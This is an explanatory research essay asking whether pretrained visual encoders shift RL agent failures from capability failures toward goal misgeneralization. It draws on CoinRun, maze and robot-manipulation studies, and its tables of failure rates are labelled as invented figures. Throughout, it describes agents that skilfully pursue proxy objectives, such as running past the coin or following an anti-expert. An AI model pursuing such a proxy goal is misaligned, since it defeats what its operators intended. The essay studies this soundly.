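# Whether pretrained perception shifts agent failures from capability to goal type

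## Two ways for an agent to fail, and what pretraining might change

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes and acts, for example to control a video game character, a robot arm or a web browser. Its policy is the learned function that turns observations, and any instruction, into actions. When the observations are images, the policy begins with an encoder, the layers of a neural network that turn pixels into numbers called features. Some features may come to track a wall, an enemy or a coin, and the later layers compute the action from the features.

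An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns everything from its own task, including how to see. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to a numerical reward become more likely. The alternative to training from scratch is to take a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large body of general data such as photographs or web text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task at hand. Modern frontier systems typically go through several rounds of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists self-supervised pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of reinforcement learning.

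Agents tend to fail under distribution shift, when the situations they meet in testing or use differ from those they met in training. Agents that learned from raw pixels often fail under such a shift because the encoder stops producing usable features. A pretrained encoder has processed far more varied images and may be more robust. The conjecture is that the remaining failures would then more often be ones in which the agent sees and moves well but pursues the wrong goal. Single cases are easy to find. For example, a robot policy in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) that is told to put a plate on a cabinet can instead pick up the familiar bowl, with a clean grasp. It is much harder to say whether such cases become more common with pretraining, partly because "more common" has at least three meanings here.

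### Two failures in one game

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them, some of them moving. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character reaches the coin, dies, or has played for 1,000 time steps. A generator builds each level from a random seed, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

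Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same generator. They found that agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still overfit somewhat with 16,000. Unseen levels of this kind are a milder test than a distribution shift, because the coin is at the right-hand end of every training and test level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed the generator's rules between training and testing in a version of the game. Their agent was a convolutional network (the usual type for images) with two outputs, one for the action and one for an estimate of future reward. It trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which is enough to play well. The trained agent can then fail in two quite different ways.

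One is to spoil the picture. In the slides of the talk that went with the paper, Langosco and colleagues corrupt the agent's observations by changing the contrast, and the agent blunders. The level is the same, the coin is where it always was, and the skill is gone. This is a capability failure. (The slides give no failure rates, so it serves as an illustration and no more.)

The other way to make the agent fail is to keep the visuals the same and move the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is a goal failure, or goal misgeneralization. Getting the coin and going right had required the same moves in training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right. Langosco and colleagues checked this interpretation by making the end wall permeable.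 An agent whose objective was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but theirs passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it slightly less often than a policy that ignored coins would have.

An objective like this, which matches the intended one in training but differs from it under the shift, is a proxy objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly when a shift can reveal a proxy. The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set margin. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a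 higher probability β in deployment. The worrying case has α near zero and β near one.

Moving the coin is a shift of this kind, but changing the contrast isn't. If the coin stays at the far right, an agent that merely runs right will collect it in every level it survives, and the experimenter will score a success. So a test that changes only how the image looks will record no goal failures of this sort, however wrong the learned objective is. How often agents fail in one way or the other therefore depends on the particular shift as well as on the agent.

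This also limits what we can conclude from CoinRun itself. Langosco and colleagues plot how often both failures occur, but they count deaths and stalls on the training levels and missed coins on the levels where the coin was moved. The plot therefore doesn't show the failure mix, meaning the proportions of the different failures under the same shift.

### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by the agent's behaviour. It occurs when an agent trained on reward R, the intended objective, gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′, which they call its behavioural objective. To make "acting capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. One is a weighted mixture over goal-directed agents, each pursuing some reward function.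 The other is a mixture over "devices", policies that map observations to actions without any goal. The failure is a goal failure if test reward is low and, on average, the agent mixture gives the observed paths a higher probability than the device mixture does.

They tested this in a small grid world, on paths they had constructed by rule. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led reliably to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 to paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable for anything much larger. In CoinRun they instead sorted outcomes, counting a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck and as a goal failure if it missed the coin and reached the end.

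In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. If the agent could not have achieved the intended goal, they call the failure a capability failure. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little prompting or fine-tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

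In their main example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. Flipping the agent's view upside down makes it get stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a bad order replaces the expert, the agent follows it just as skilfully and accumulates penalties, even though it can observe them. It scores far worse than an agent that moves at random.

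Neither definition refers to the agent's internal workings. Shah and colleagues state that theirs requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue one, and "goal" has the same purely behavioural sense below. The split between the two kinds of failure predates both papers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace it to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 distinguished benign failures of generalization, where the agent is no longer capable, from malign ones, where it capably pursues something unintended.

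The two definitions usually agree, but they can disagree about CoinRun in a way that matters for pretraining. Langosco and colleagues allow that the agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Suppose the network's features register a coin only when it lies beside the end wall. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, running past the coin is still a goal failure, because the agent competently navigated to a destination. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether brief fine-tuning would get the agent to collect coins wherever they lie. It might not, if the encoder effectively can't detect misplaced coins.

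If the agent instead had a pretrained encoder that detected coins anywhere and still ran past them, its behavior on screen would be the same, but the run would clearly be a goal failure under both definitions. A study using the stricter definition could therefore report more goal failures after pretraining simply because more runs qualify.

Readers have argued over such borderline cases from the beginning. One commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that the researchers behind the Shah paper published alongside it, objects that the examples look like capability failures. In one example, the commenter says, the environment changes suddenly and nobody gave the system the means to adapt, so of course it fails. Another agent kept learning as it chopped trees and nearly wiped them out before it learned restraint, and the commenter says it eventually achieved the intended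 goal. The objection about adapting is hard to defend for the agent that followed the anti-expert, because that agent could see the penalties.

### Which failures a better encoder could remove

"Capability failure" is too broad a label for the question about pretraining. It covers both perceptual failures, in which the agent's features misrepresent the scene, and execution failures, in which the agent heads for the right target but cannot complete the action. The conjecture about pretrained perception concerns only perceptual failures, since better features would not obviously stop a gripper from slipping.

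Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give unusually clear examples of both kinds of failure in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained a CoinRun agent for about two billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200, and then analyzed some of the failures step by step. In one of them, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. That looks like an execution failure, since the enemy's position was clear.

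They also caused a perceptual failure on purpose. They found the internal feature that responds to buzzsaws, one of the game's fixed obstacles, and edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to them. Over 10,000 levels, the share lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the share lost to other causes hardly changed. The agent could still jump as well as before, but it no longer detected the buzzsaws it needed to jump over.

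Some failures don't fit neatly into either category. In another case that Hilton and colleagues analyze, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late. The agent's features didn't represent the buzzsaw, but it wasn't visible in the image either. Because the network had no memory of earlier frames, no encoder, pretrained or otherwise, could have detected the buzzsaw from that image alone.

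A model can encode the relevant visual evidence and still give a wrong answer. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) examines wrong answers from two vision-language models (models pretrained on images and text together), using a detector on their internal features to check for that evidence. It estimates that the evidence was present in 84.4% of the errors of one model, LLaVA, and 70.0% of the errors of the other. These figures could include cases where the detector found information in a form that the rest of the model couldn't use. Still, they are a good reason to define perceptual failure by the features and check the features directly, since watching an agent run past a coin doesn't show whether it encoded the coin.

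### Three versions of the claim

Shah and colleagues mention pretraining among the techniques that often make systems more robust in general, and they list the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization as an open question. The closest thing to an argument that pretraining might shift failures from capability to goals comes from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). It considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted outcomes. A better transition model should make the agent more competent. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better transition model can also increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

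The conjecture is roughly this claim with "encoder" in place of "transition model". The fit is loose because the planning agent's reward model is a separate part, whereas an encoder's features feed everything that comes after them, including whatever in the network plays the role of a goal. Better features might therefore correct the bias too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose and evaluate their own targets, and treats competence at reaching targets and the validity of those targets as separate dimensions. It argues that a better estimate of which targets are reachable can improve both. A reduction in capability failures need not increase goal failures.

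"Pretraining shifts failures towards the goal type" could mean any of the following:

- Goal failures make up a larger share of all failures.
- Goal failures happen more often per episode (one complete run of the task).
- Goal failures happen more often among the episodes in which the agent stays competent.

The example below, with invented numbers, shows how far these can differ. Suppose two agents, identical except for their encoders, each play 100 episodes under the same shift, which separates the proxy from the intended objective. "Breakdowns" are capability failures of any sort, and a competent episode ends in either success or a skilful run to the wrong place.

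| Invented figures | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 80 |
| Breakdowns | 70 | 12 |
| Wrong-goal runs | 10 | 8 |
| Goal failures as a share of all failures | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Goal failures per episode | 10 of 100 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Goal failures among competent episodes | 10 of 30 (33%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |

Three claims would all be true of the same 200 episodes: that pretraining more than tripled the share of failures due to a wrong goal, that it cut the number of wrong-goal runs by a fifth, and that it made a competent run nearly four times less likely to pursue the wrong goal.

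Let *c* be the probability that an episode is competent, and *g* the probability that a competent episode pursues the wrong goal. Breakdowns occur at the rate 1 − *c* and goal failures at the rate *cg*, so goal failures make up a share *cg* / (1 − *c* + *cg*) of all failures. For any fixed *g* between zero and one, this share rises with *c* and reaches 100% when the agent never breaks down. The ratio of goal failures to breakdowns is *g* times the odds of competence, *c* / (1 − *c*). In the example, those odds rise about seventeenfold while *g* falls by a factor of less than four, so the share rises even though the pretrained agent is better on every measure an operator would care about.

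Almost any change that reduces capability failures without affecting goals, such as a better camera or an easier level, will therefore increase the share of failures that are goal failures. That share is useful for deciding what to fix next, since 40% of the remaining failures is a lot, but its increase doesn't show that pretraining gives agents worse goals.

For somebody deciding whether to deploy the agent, the rate per episode and the harm from each failure matter more. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. The agent that follows the anti-expert and scores worse than random is a mild example. Eight goal failures by a more capable agent could in principle do more harm than ten by a clumsier one, and counting episodes would not show this.

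### Masking

In the from-scratch column, the agent broke down in 70 of the 100 episodes, so we can't tell what goal it would have pursued in those episodes if it had kept going. An agent that dies at the first buzzsaw because it perceives the level poorly never reaches the point where the path to the coin splits from the path to the end of the level.

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that better perception only cuts the breakdowns from 70 to 12. The learned objective is unchanged, so one competent run in three still goes to the wrong place. Of the 88 episodes that are now competent, about 29 are wrong-goal runs. The rate of goal failures per episode has nearly tripled, from 10% to 29%, and their share of all failures has risen from 12.5% to about 71%. Pretraining exposed these additional goal failures by reducing breakdowns, but somebody who looked only at those two figures might well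 conclude that it had corrupted the agent's goals. Only the rate among competent episodes, which stays at one in three, shows that the objective did not change.

Even that rate is an imperfect guide. The from-scratch agent's 30 completed episodes were probably the easier ones, while the pretrained agent's 88 include harder levels, where the coin may lie further off the direct route. A difference in *g* could then come entirely from the levels rather than the objective. Comparing the two agents only on levels where both stay competent would remove most of this problem, but would also discard the hard levels, which may be the interesting ones.

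Bad perception can also produce what looks like a goal failure. If an encoder detects obstacles well but coins badly, the agent will run skilfully past the coin because the coin is missing from its features. A better encoder can therefore reduce the number of goal failures by letting the agent detect what it was meant to pursue. But it can also increase the number by letting more episodes get far enough to show which objective the agent is pursuing, so the net effect could be either an increase or a decrease.

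Some informal evidence suggests that masking is a practical problem. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes the work behind a grid-world demonstration meant to show an agent that keeps collecting shields long after it should have switched to apples. At one stage the agent never learned competent path planning and seemed to move around semi-randomly, and the researchers had to adjust the setup before any wrong goal became visible. A commenter on the post concludes that misgeneralizing while staying competent isn't the default in most situations. The person who replies agrees about the systems of the time, because they weren't very general or competent, but expects this to change as systems improve, a forecast they give no data to support.

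Brown and Young give an example of a measurement that allows for masking. They trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes per pair of objects. In each episode, the agent reached one object first, the other first, or neither within 200 steps. Because "neither" was recorded separately, an agent that got lost was not counted as preferring either object. The remaining preferences were fairly orderly. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. But Brown and Young trained their convolutional agents on mazes alone, so the experiment does not test whether a general-purpose pretrained encoder would make "neither" less common and reveal any preferences it had masked.

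## What pretrained visual encoders do to perceptual failures

Since about 2021, several groups have given agents a general-purpose encoder and then changed how the scene looks, mostly in simulated robot and driving tasks. Their results bear on the first half of the conjecture, that pretraining reduces perceptual failures. It seems to reduce them when the change in appearance is large and unlike anything in training, but often not when the change is mild. However, the comparisons are imperfect, and most of the studies recorded only a score, so we know little about what the agents did when they failed.

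### How an encoder joins a policy

The simplest way to use a pretrained encoder is to freeze it, which means keeping its weights fixed and training only a small policy network on top. Full fine-tuning also trains every weight in the encoder on the task, usually in small steps. Partial fine-tuning adjusts only some of the encoder's layers, normally the last ones.

Most of the encoders below are either ResNets or vision transformers. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others, a quantity called attention. Many of these encoders were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Two larger models, CLIP and DINOv2, were trained on 400 million images with captions and 142 million images without captions, respectively.

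Pretrained visual features should, intuitively, survive a change of lighting, texture or clutter. An agent that trains in a single room can use anything in that room as a cue, including the grain of the table, because nothing in training penalizes this. A network that must recognize the same kinds of object in many photographs can't depend on one table or one lamp. Shah and Kumar (2021) argue more generally in *RRL* that features learned from a wide enough range of real scenes should stay useful on whatever images the agent comes across. They also give a reason to freeze the encoder. An agent's views change as its behaviour changes, so an encoder that learns alongside the policy may keep receiving images it can't yet represent well.

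The stability could also come from the way pretraining alters images. Many pretraining methods crop, blur or recolour each photograph and train the network to give the altered copies similar features. An agent trained from scratch can have its images altered in the same way, so it isn't obvious that the photographs add anything.

### Early results with frozen features

Shah and Kumar trained a policy to control a simulated robot hand using a frozen ResNet that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The policy first imitated 25 human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. It performed nearly as well as a policy that received the exact state from the simulator. Shah and Kumar also report that it coped better with visual distractors than FERM, an earlier method that learns its features from images of the task.

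Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested robustness more thoroughly in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They also froze an ImageNet ResNet, but trained the policy on top of it using only reinforcement learning. The agents learned to control simple simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker. In the hardest test, the researchers replaced the background with fast-changing video and removed the visible ground.

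In that test, agents with the frozen encoder earned about 55% more reward on average than the best earlier method, SVEA, which trains its encoder from scratch on altered images. The gain varied a lot between tasks. The agents averaged 762 against SVEA's 335 when spinning an object with a finger, but only 401 against 393 when swinging up a pole. Most of the advantage disappeared under milder changes. When only the colours changed, the frozen encoder was roughly level with the best from-scratch methods, and it did worse than SVEA on the pole task (749 against 837).

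Yuan and colleagues also examined the encoders' features directly, which few of these studies do. They showed the encoders two images of the walker in the same pose against different backgrounds. Ideally the features would be identical, since nothing relevant to walking had changed. The average difference between the features was 50.9% smaller with the pretrained encoder than with SVEA's. This supports the view that the higher scores came from better perception, at least when backgrounds change.

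### Augmentation as a rival explanation

Data augmentation, the practice of altering training images, is a serious alternative to pretraining. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares three frozen encoders with a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The encoders were PVR, a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet; R3M, a ResNet pretrained on first-person video; and MVP, a vision transformer pretrained on images of people handling things. The comparison covered 17 tasks, two of them on a real robot.

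The from-scratch network, trained without augmentation to imitate demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, succeeded 22.0% of the time. Adding small random shifts to the training images raised this to 74.8%, not far behind the 81.3% of the best frozen encoder. A study that compared pretraining only with the unaugmented network would have credited pretraining on photographs with a gain that image shifts alone could mostly match.

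To test robustness, Hansen and colleagues trained policies by imitation in an unvarying scene and then changed its appearance. With randomized colours, the best frozen encoder had a normalized score of 37.2, compared with 53.1 for a from-scratch network whose training images included random colour changes. With video backgrounds, the best frozen encoder scored 9.2, compared with 46.6 for a from-scratch network whose training images had other pictures blended into them. Among the frozen encoders, PVR was more robust because its pretraining had included colour changes. R3M and MVP, which were pretrained without them, were no more robust than the from-scratch network trained with its ordinary small image shifts.

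For simple scenes, deliberate variation in the images may matter more than their source. I would not extend this to realistic scenes, and neither do Hansen and colleagues, who suspect that the standard benchmarks are too simple to show the benefits of pretraining.

Yuan and colleagues found some evidence for that suspicion. In CARLA, a fairly realistic driving simulator, the methods that relied on augmentation failed to adapt to new weather, while the frozen ImageNet encoder lost little performance.

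### Which features stay stable

Pretrained encoders also differ greatly from one another. Burns, Witzel and colleagues compared 15 of them in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023), using ten simulated tasks such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They froze each encoder, trained a small network on top to imitate ten demonstrations, and then changed the lighting or textures, or added one, three or nine irrelevant objects. Two camera angles and three random seeds per task gave 60 policies per encoder.

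Encoders designed for robot manipulation did well in the training scenes but were no more robust to scene changes than ordinary ImageNet models. The best of them ranked seventh. The success rate of one early version of MVP fell from 39.86% to 6.63%, so pretraining on video that looks relevant does not guarantee robust perception.

Among vision transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how well the attention picked out whole objects, although the networks weren't trained to outline them. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A is the set of pixels the attention selects and B is the set that belongs to the object. The index is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. ImageNet classification accuracy predicted robustness poorly. Since all 15 encoders were pretrained, we can't tell from this experiment how much better they were than an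 encoder trained from scratch.

An encoder can also preserve too much. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a large dataset of recorded episodes in which the background, the camera and the agent's colour could all vary. One of the paper's encoders was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into features and then reconstructs the image from them. For the reconstruction to be accurate, the features must describe everything in the image, including a video playing behind the agent. Another encoder learned to infer which action led from one frame to the next, which in theory requires information only about what the agent controls.

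Neither kind of pretraining helped in the main test, nor did a frozen DINO encoder, the predecessor of DINOv2. Training the whole policy at once by imitation worked best overall. But this is weak evidence against general pretraining. Only DINO had learned from general data, and it received 64-by-64-pixel images padded to 224 by 224, so the scene filled about 8% of its input. The distractors also appeared in the training episodes, so the test measured learning amid clutter more than coping with a new scene. Pretraining on lower-quality episodes did help when expert demonstrations were scarce.

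Ortiz and colleagues trained some policies on the simulator's exact state instead of images, a comparison that other studies could usefully copy. When such a policy fails, the cause can't be perceptual, because the policy doesn't use images. Policies that worked from images did much worse, which suggests that perception still accounted for a large part of their failures.

### A disagreement about severe shifts

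The sharpest disagreement concerns model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict the next state and reward and uses these predictions to plan or train its policy. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) put a range of frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, into two such systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. A single trainable layer connected the encoder to the rest of the agent. In most of the ten tasks, they varied colours, shapes or sizes, trained on 80% of the variations and tested on the remaining 20%. In the others, they held out 20% of the combinations of objects and positions.

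Agents trained from scratch mostly outperformed those with pretrained encoders, on both the training variations and the unseen ones. Even autoencoders pretrained on images of the same tasks did worse. Schneider and colleagues used a pendulum task to investigate why. Agents with pretrained encoders predicted the next state about as well as the from-scratch agents, but generally predicted rewards less accurately. Across the agents, larger reward errors correlated with lower task performance (−0.66), while errors in predicting the next state had little relation to it (−0.22). Features trained on photographs may leave out details that determine the reward.

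The finding resembles the case Ngo and colleagues describe, of a planning agent with a good model of the world but a biased model of reward. However, an inaccurate reward model isn't necessarily biased. It may lead to aimless behaviour just as easily as to skilful pursuit of a proxy, and the returns that Schneider and colleagues recorded don't distinguish between the two.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) reported a much more favourable result a year later in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the encoder in DreamerV3 with DINOv2 or CLIP and tried each one frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned. Partial fine-tuning adjusted the last quarter of the layers, and the encoder learned at a tenth of the rate of the rest of the agent. Including the from-scratch baseline, they trained seven configurations with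 three random seeds each.

In one task, agents used a robot arm to pick up an object and carry it to a green sphere. In the mild test, the objects were new and lay just outside the area used in training. Scores fell by only 4.7% on average, and the from-scratch agents stayed ahead of the pretrained ones, much as Schneider and colleagues had found. In the severe test, Jones and colleagues also replaced the light wooden tabletop with a darker one. The from-scratch agents' scores fell by 106%, on a scale where a random policy gets zero, so they did worse than random. The score of the best pretrained agent, which used a partly fine-tuned DINOv2, fell by 28%.

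The other task was highway driving, with training in bright, mostly sunny conditions. Agents trained from scratch lost 79% of their score in cloud, rain and fog, and 87% in bad weather at night. Those with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%, respectively.

The severity of the shift explains most of the disagreement. Schneider and colleagues had trained their agents on many colours, so a new colour was a familiar kind of change. Jones and colleagues changed something that had stayed constant throughout training, so nothing in training would have taught their agents to ignore it. This explanation is fairly convincing because Jones and colleagues reproduced the earlier result under mild conditions with the same algorithm. The mild test was also easy for a convolutional network, whose filters respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears.

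Freezing the encoder explains less than Schneider and colleagues supposed. A frozen encoder can't add a detail that matters for reward if its features lack it, and in the tabletop experiments more fine-tuning did improve scores in the training scene. But frozen encoders were among the most robust in the severe tests, so freezing can't be the general reason agents fail in new scenes.

Losing spatial detail hurts performance in some cases. Frozen CLIP did much worse than the other agents at driving, even in the training conditions. Jones and colleagues used a single 768-number summary of the whole image from CLIP, but separate features for each of 256 patches from DINOv2. A summary may encode that a car is present without locating it precisely enough for the agent to avoid it. Yuan and colleagues found something similar with their ResNet. Under changed colours, the walker scored 884 with features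 from the second stage and 306 with the more abstract features from the fourth and last stage.

Jones and colleagues' gain may not be due entirely to pretraining. DINOv2 and CLIP were vision transformers with 21 million and 88 million parameters, while the baseline was a convolutional network with 5.1 million. The pretrained encoders also received sharper images. None of the seven configurations was a network trained from scratch with strong augmentation, the alternative to pretraining that had done so well for Hansen and colleagues. Each configuration was run with only three seeds.

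### How much to fine-tune

Comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder avoids differences in size and design. In Jones and colleagues' severe tests, full fine-tuning removed most of the benefit of pretraining. The fully fine-tuned agents failed in the same way as the from-scratch ones on the tabletop, and at driving they handled moderate weather but failed badly at night. Partial fine-tuning gave the best result under the hardest shift in three of the four combinations of encoder and task, but freezing was better for DINOv2 at driving.

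The likely cause is that fine-tuning makes encoders forget some of what they learned in pretraining. Jones and colleagues tested how well each encoder's features could still classify ImageNet photographs after training on the task, and accuracy dropped sharply as they fine-tuned more of the network. This accuracy correlated strongly with robustness (0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the tabletop). Burns and colleagues had found no such link, but their main comparisons all used frozen encoders, so nothing had been forgotten. Robot policies can lose language ability in a similar way.

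Yuan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the encoder reduced robustness. Against video backgrounds, the walker's score fell from 600 with the frozen encoder to 455 with the fine-tuned one. Hansen and colleagues evaluated fine-tuning more favorably, but the success rates below come from the simulated hand in its ordinary training scene, so they don't measure robustness.

| Encoder | Frozen | Trained on the task, no augmentation | Trained on the task, with image shifts |
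|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| R3M | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| From scratch | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

Fine-tuning without augmentation made all three encoders worse. When augmentation was added, both ResNets improved considerably and overtook the network trained from scratch, but MVP, the vision transformer, stayed below its frozen score. Hansen and colleagues also report that fine-tuning with augmentation made encoders more robust to visual changes. A designer who fine-tunes therefore has some protection against forgetting, but the amount seems to depend on the encoder and the training method.

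### What a score leaves out

All of these studies measured return or success. A low score doesn't distinguish an agent that can't find the object from one that drops it or one that delivers the wrong object. Even a score below random is ambiguous. The agent that followed the anti-expert scored below random because it skilfully pursued the wrong objective. Jones and colleagues' from-scratch and fully fine-tuned agents also scored below random on the dark tabletop, but they turned the camera away from the table.

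Jones and colleagues examined what their CLIP agents attended to, to see why. All of them still attended to the green sphere. On the new tabletop, only the frozen and partly fine-tuned encoders attended strongly to the object the agent was supposed to pick up, while the fully fine-tuned encoder's attention spread across the table. They suspect that the fully fine-tuned encoder had come to rely on the old tabletop's texture. This looks like a perceptual failure, and it also hides whatever objective the agent had learned.

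Most of the shifts, like the change of contrast in CoinRun, could not have exposed a wrong objective. A few might have, such as moving the object, because an agent that had learned to reach for the usual place should miss it. In Jones and colleagues' mild test, however, the new positions were only a centimetre or two outside the old area. Burns and colleagues added irrelevant objects, which an agent could have pursued by mistake, but their success rates would be the same whether the robot arm did that or never moved.

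Burns and colleagues give the only direct description of how failures changed, based on a small experiment with a real robot. The robot had to pick up a screwdriver after they had moved it and changed the direction of the light. With an encoder initialized from MVP, the robot failed all ten attempts, generally because it could not locate the screwdriver. With one initialized from MoCo-v3, an ImageNet model whose attention picks out objects well, it succeeded in four. It located the screwdriver reliably, and its failures more often came from not finding the right place to grip it. Better perception changed the kind of failure, but the remaining failures were failures of execution.

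## Why good features do not settle which goal is learned

An encoder limits which features an agent can distinguish, but training still has to connect some of them to actions. If several connections would earn the same reward, the reward does not favor one over another. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. In standard CoinRun, running right and going for the coin earn the same reward on every training level. A perfect coin detector would let the agent go for the coin wherever it lies, but during training this earns no more reward than running right.

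Shah and colleagues state that misgeneralization can occur when two settings of a network's weights both score well on the training data but behave differently in the test. Which setting training reaches depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so it could make misgeneralization more or less likely.

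The CoinRun agent shows that the same features can support different goals. Its action output and reward estimate shared an encoder and were trained on the same levels, but the reward estimate came to favour the end wall, while the actions came to favour moving right. Langosco and colleagues compared the reward estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Yet the agent went straight through the permeable end wall, away from the place with the highest estimate.

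### How much unambiguous training it takes

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the two objectives require different moves. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Goal failures fell sharply when that share was just 2%, and fell further as it increased.

That percentage doesn't apply to other games. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, which they gradually enlarged. Performance on fully randomized mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

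Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training on a few levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, meaning that maximizing the proxy there may not maximize the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall is at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this policy. The theorem does not show that training will find it.

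In the experiments, a simulated mouse searched grid mazes for cheese. The share of training levels with the cheese away from its usual place, α, ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. One possible reason is that the dish moved around the maze too, so it was no easier to find than the cheese, whereas the corner was always in the same place.

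These agents received a 15-by-15 grid of true-or-false values in several channels rather than a picture. Goal failures persisted even though this input left almost no room for perceptual failures.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, a shortfall called regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select more of those levels. All the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal in the corner maze at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. But they can't select levels that never arise, and all but the most advanced combination failed at some of the lower values of α.

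Shah and colleagues found the same dependence on experience in the grid world with apples and shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps. The reward was informative even in the short episodes, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but a policy that always preferred shields still did well enough.

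### Colour, shape and chance

In CoinRun and the corner mazes, the agent could have learned to pursue either an object or a location. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. One possible interpretation is that the network prefers colour to shape.

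Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that shrinking the game's image to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel input made line objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. So they drew new objects in pure colours and used a small maze without dead ends. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem.

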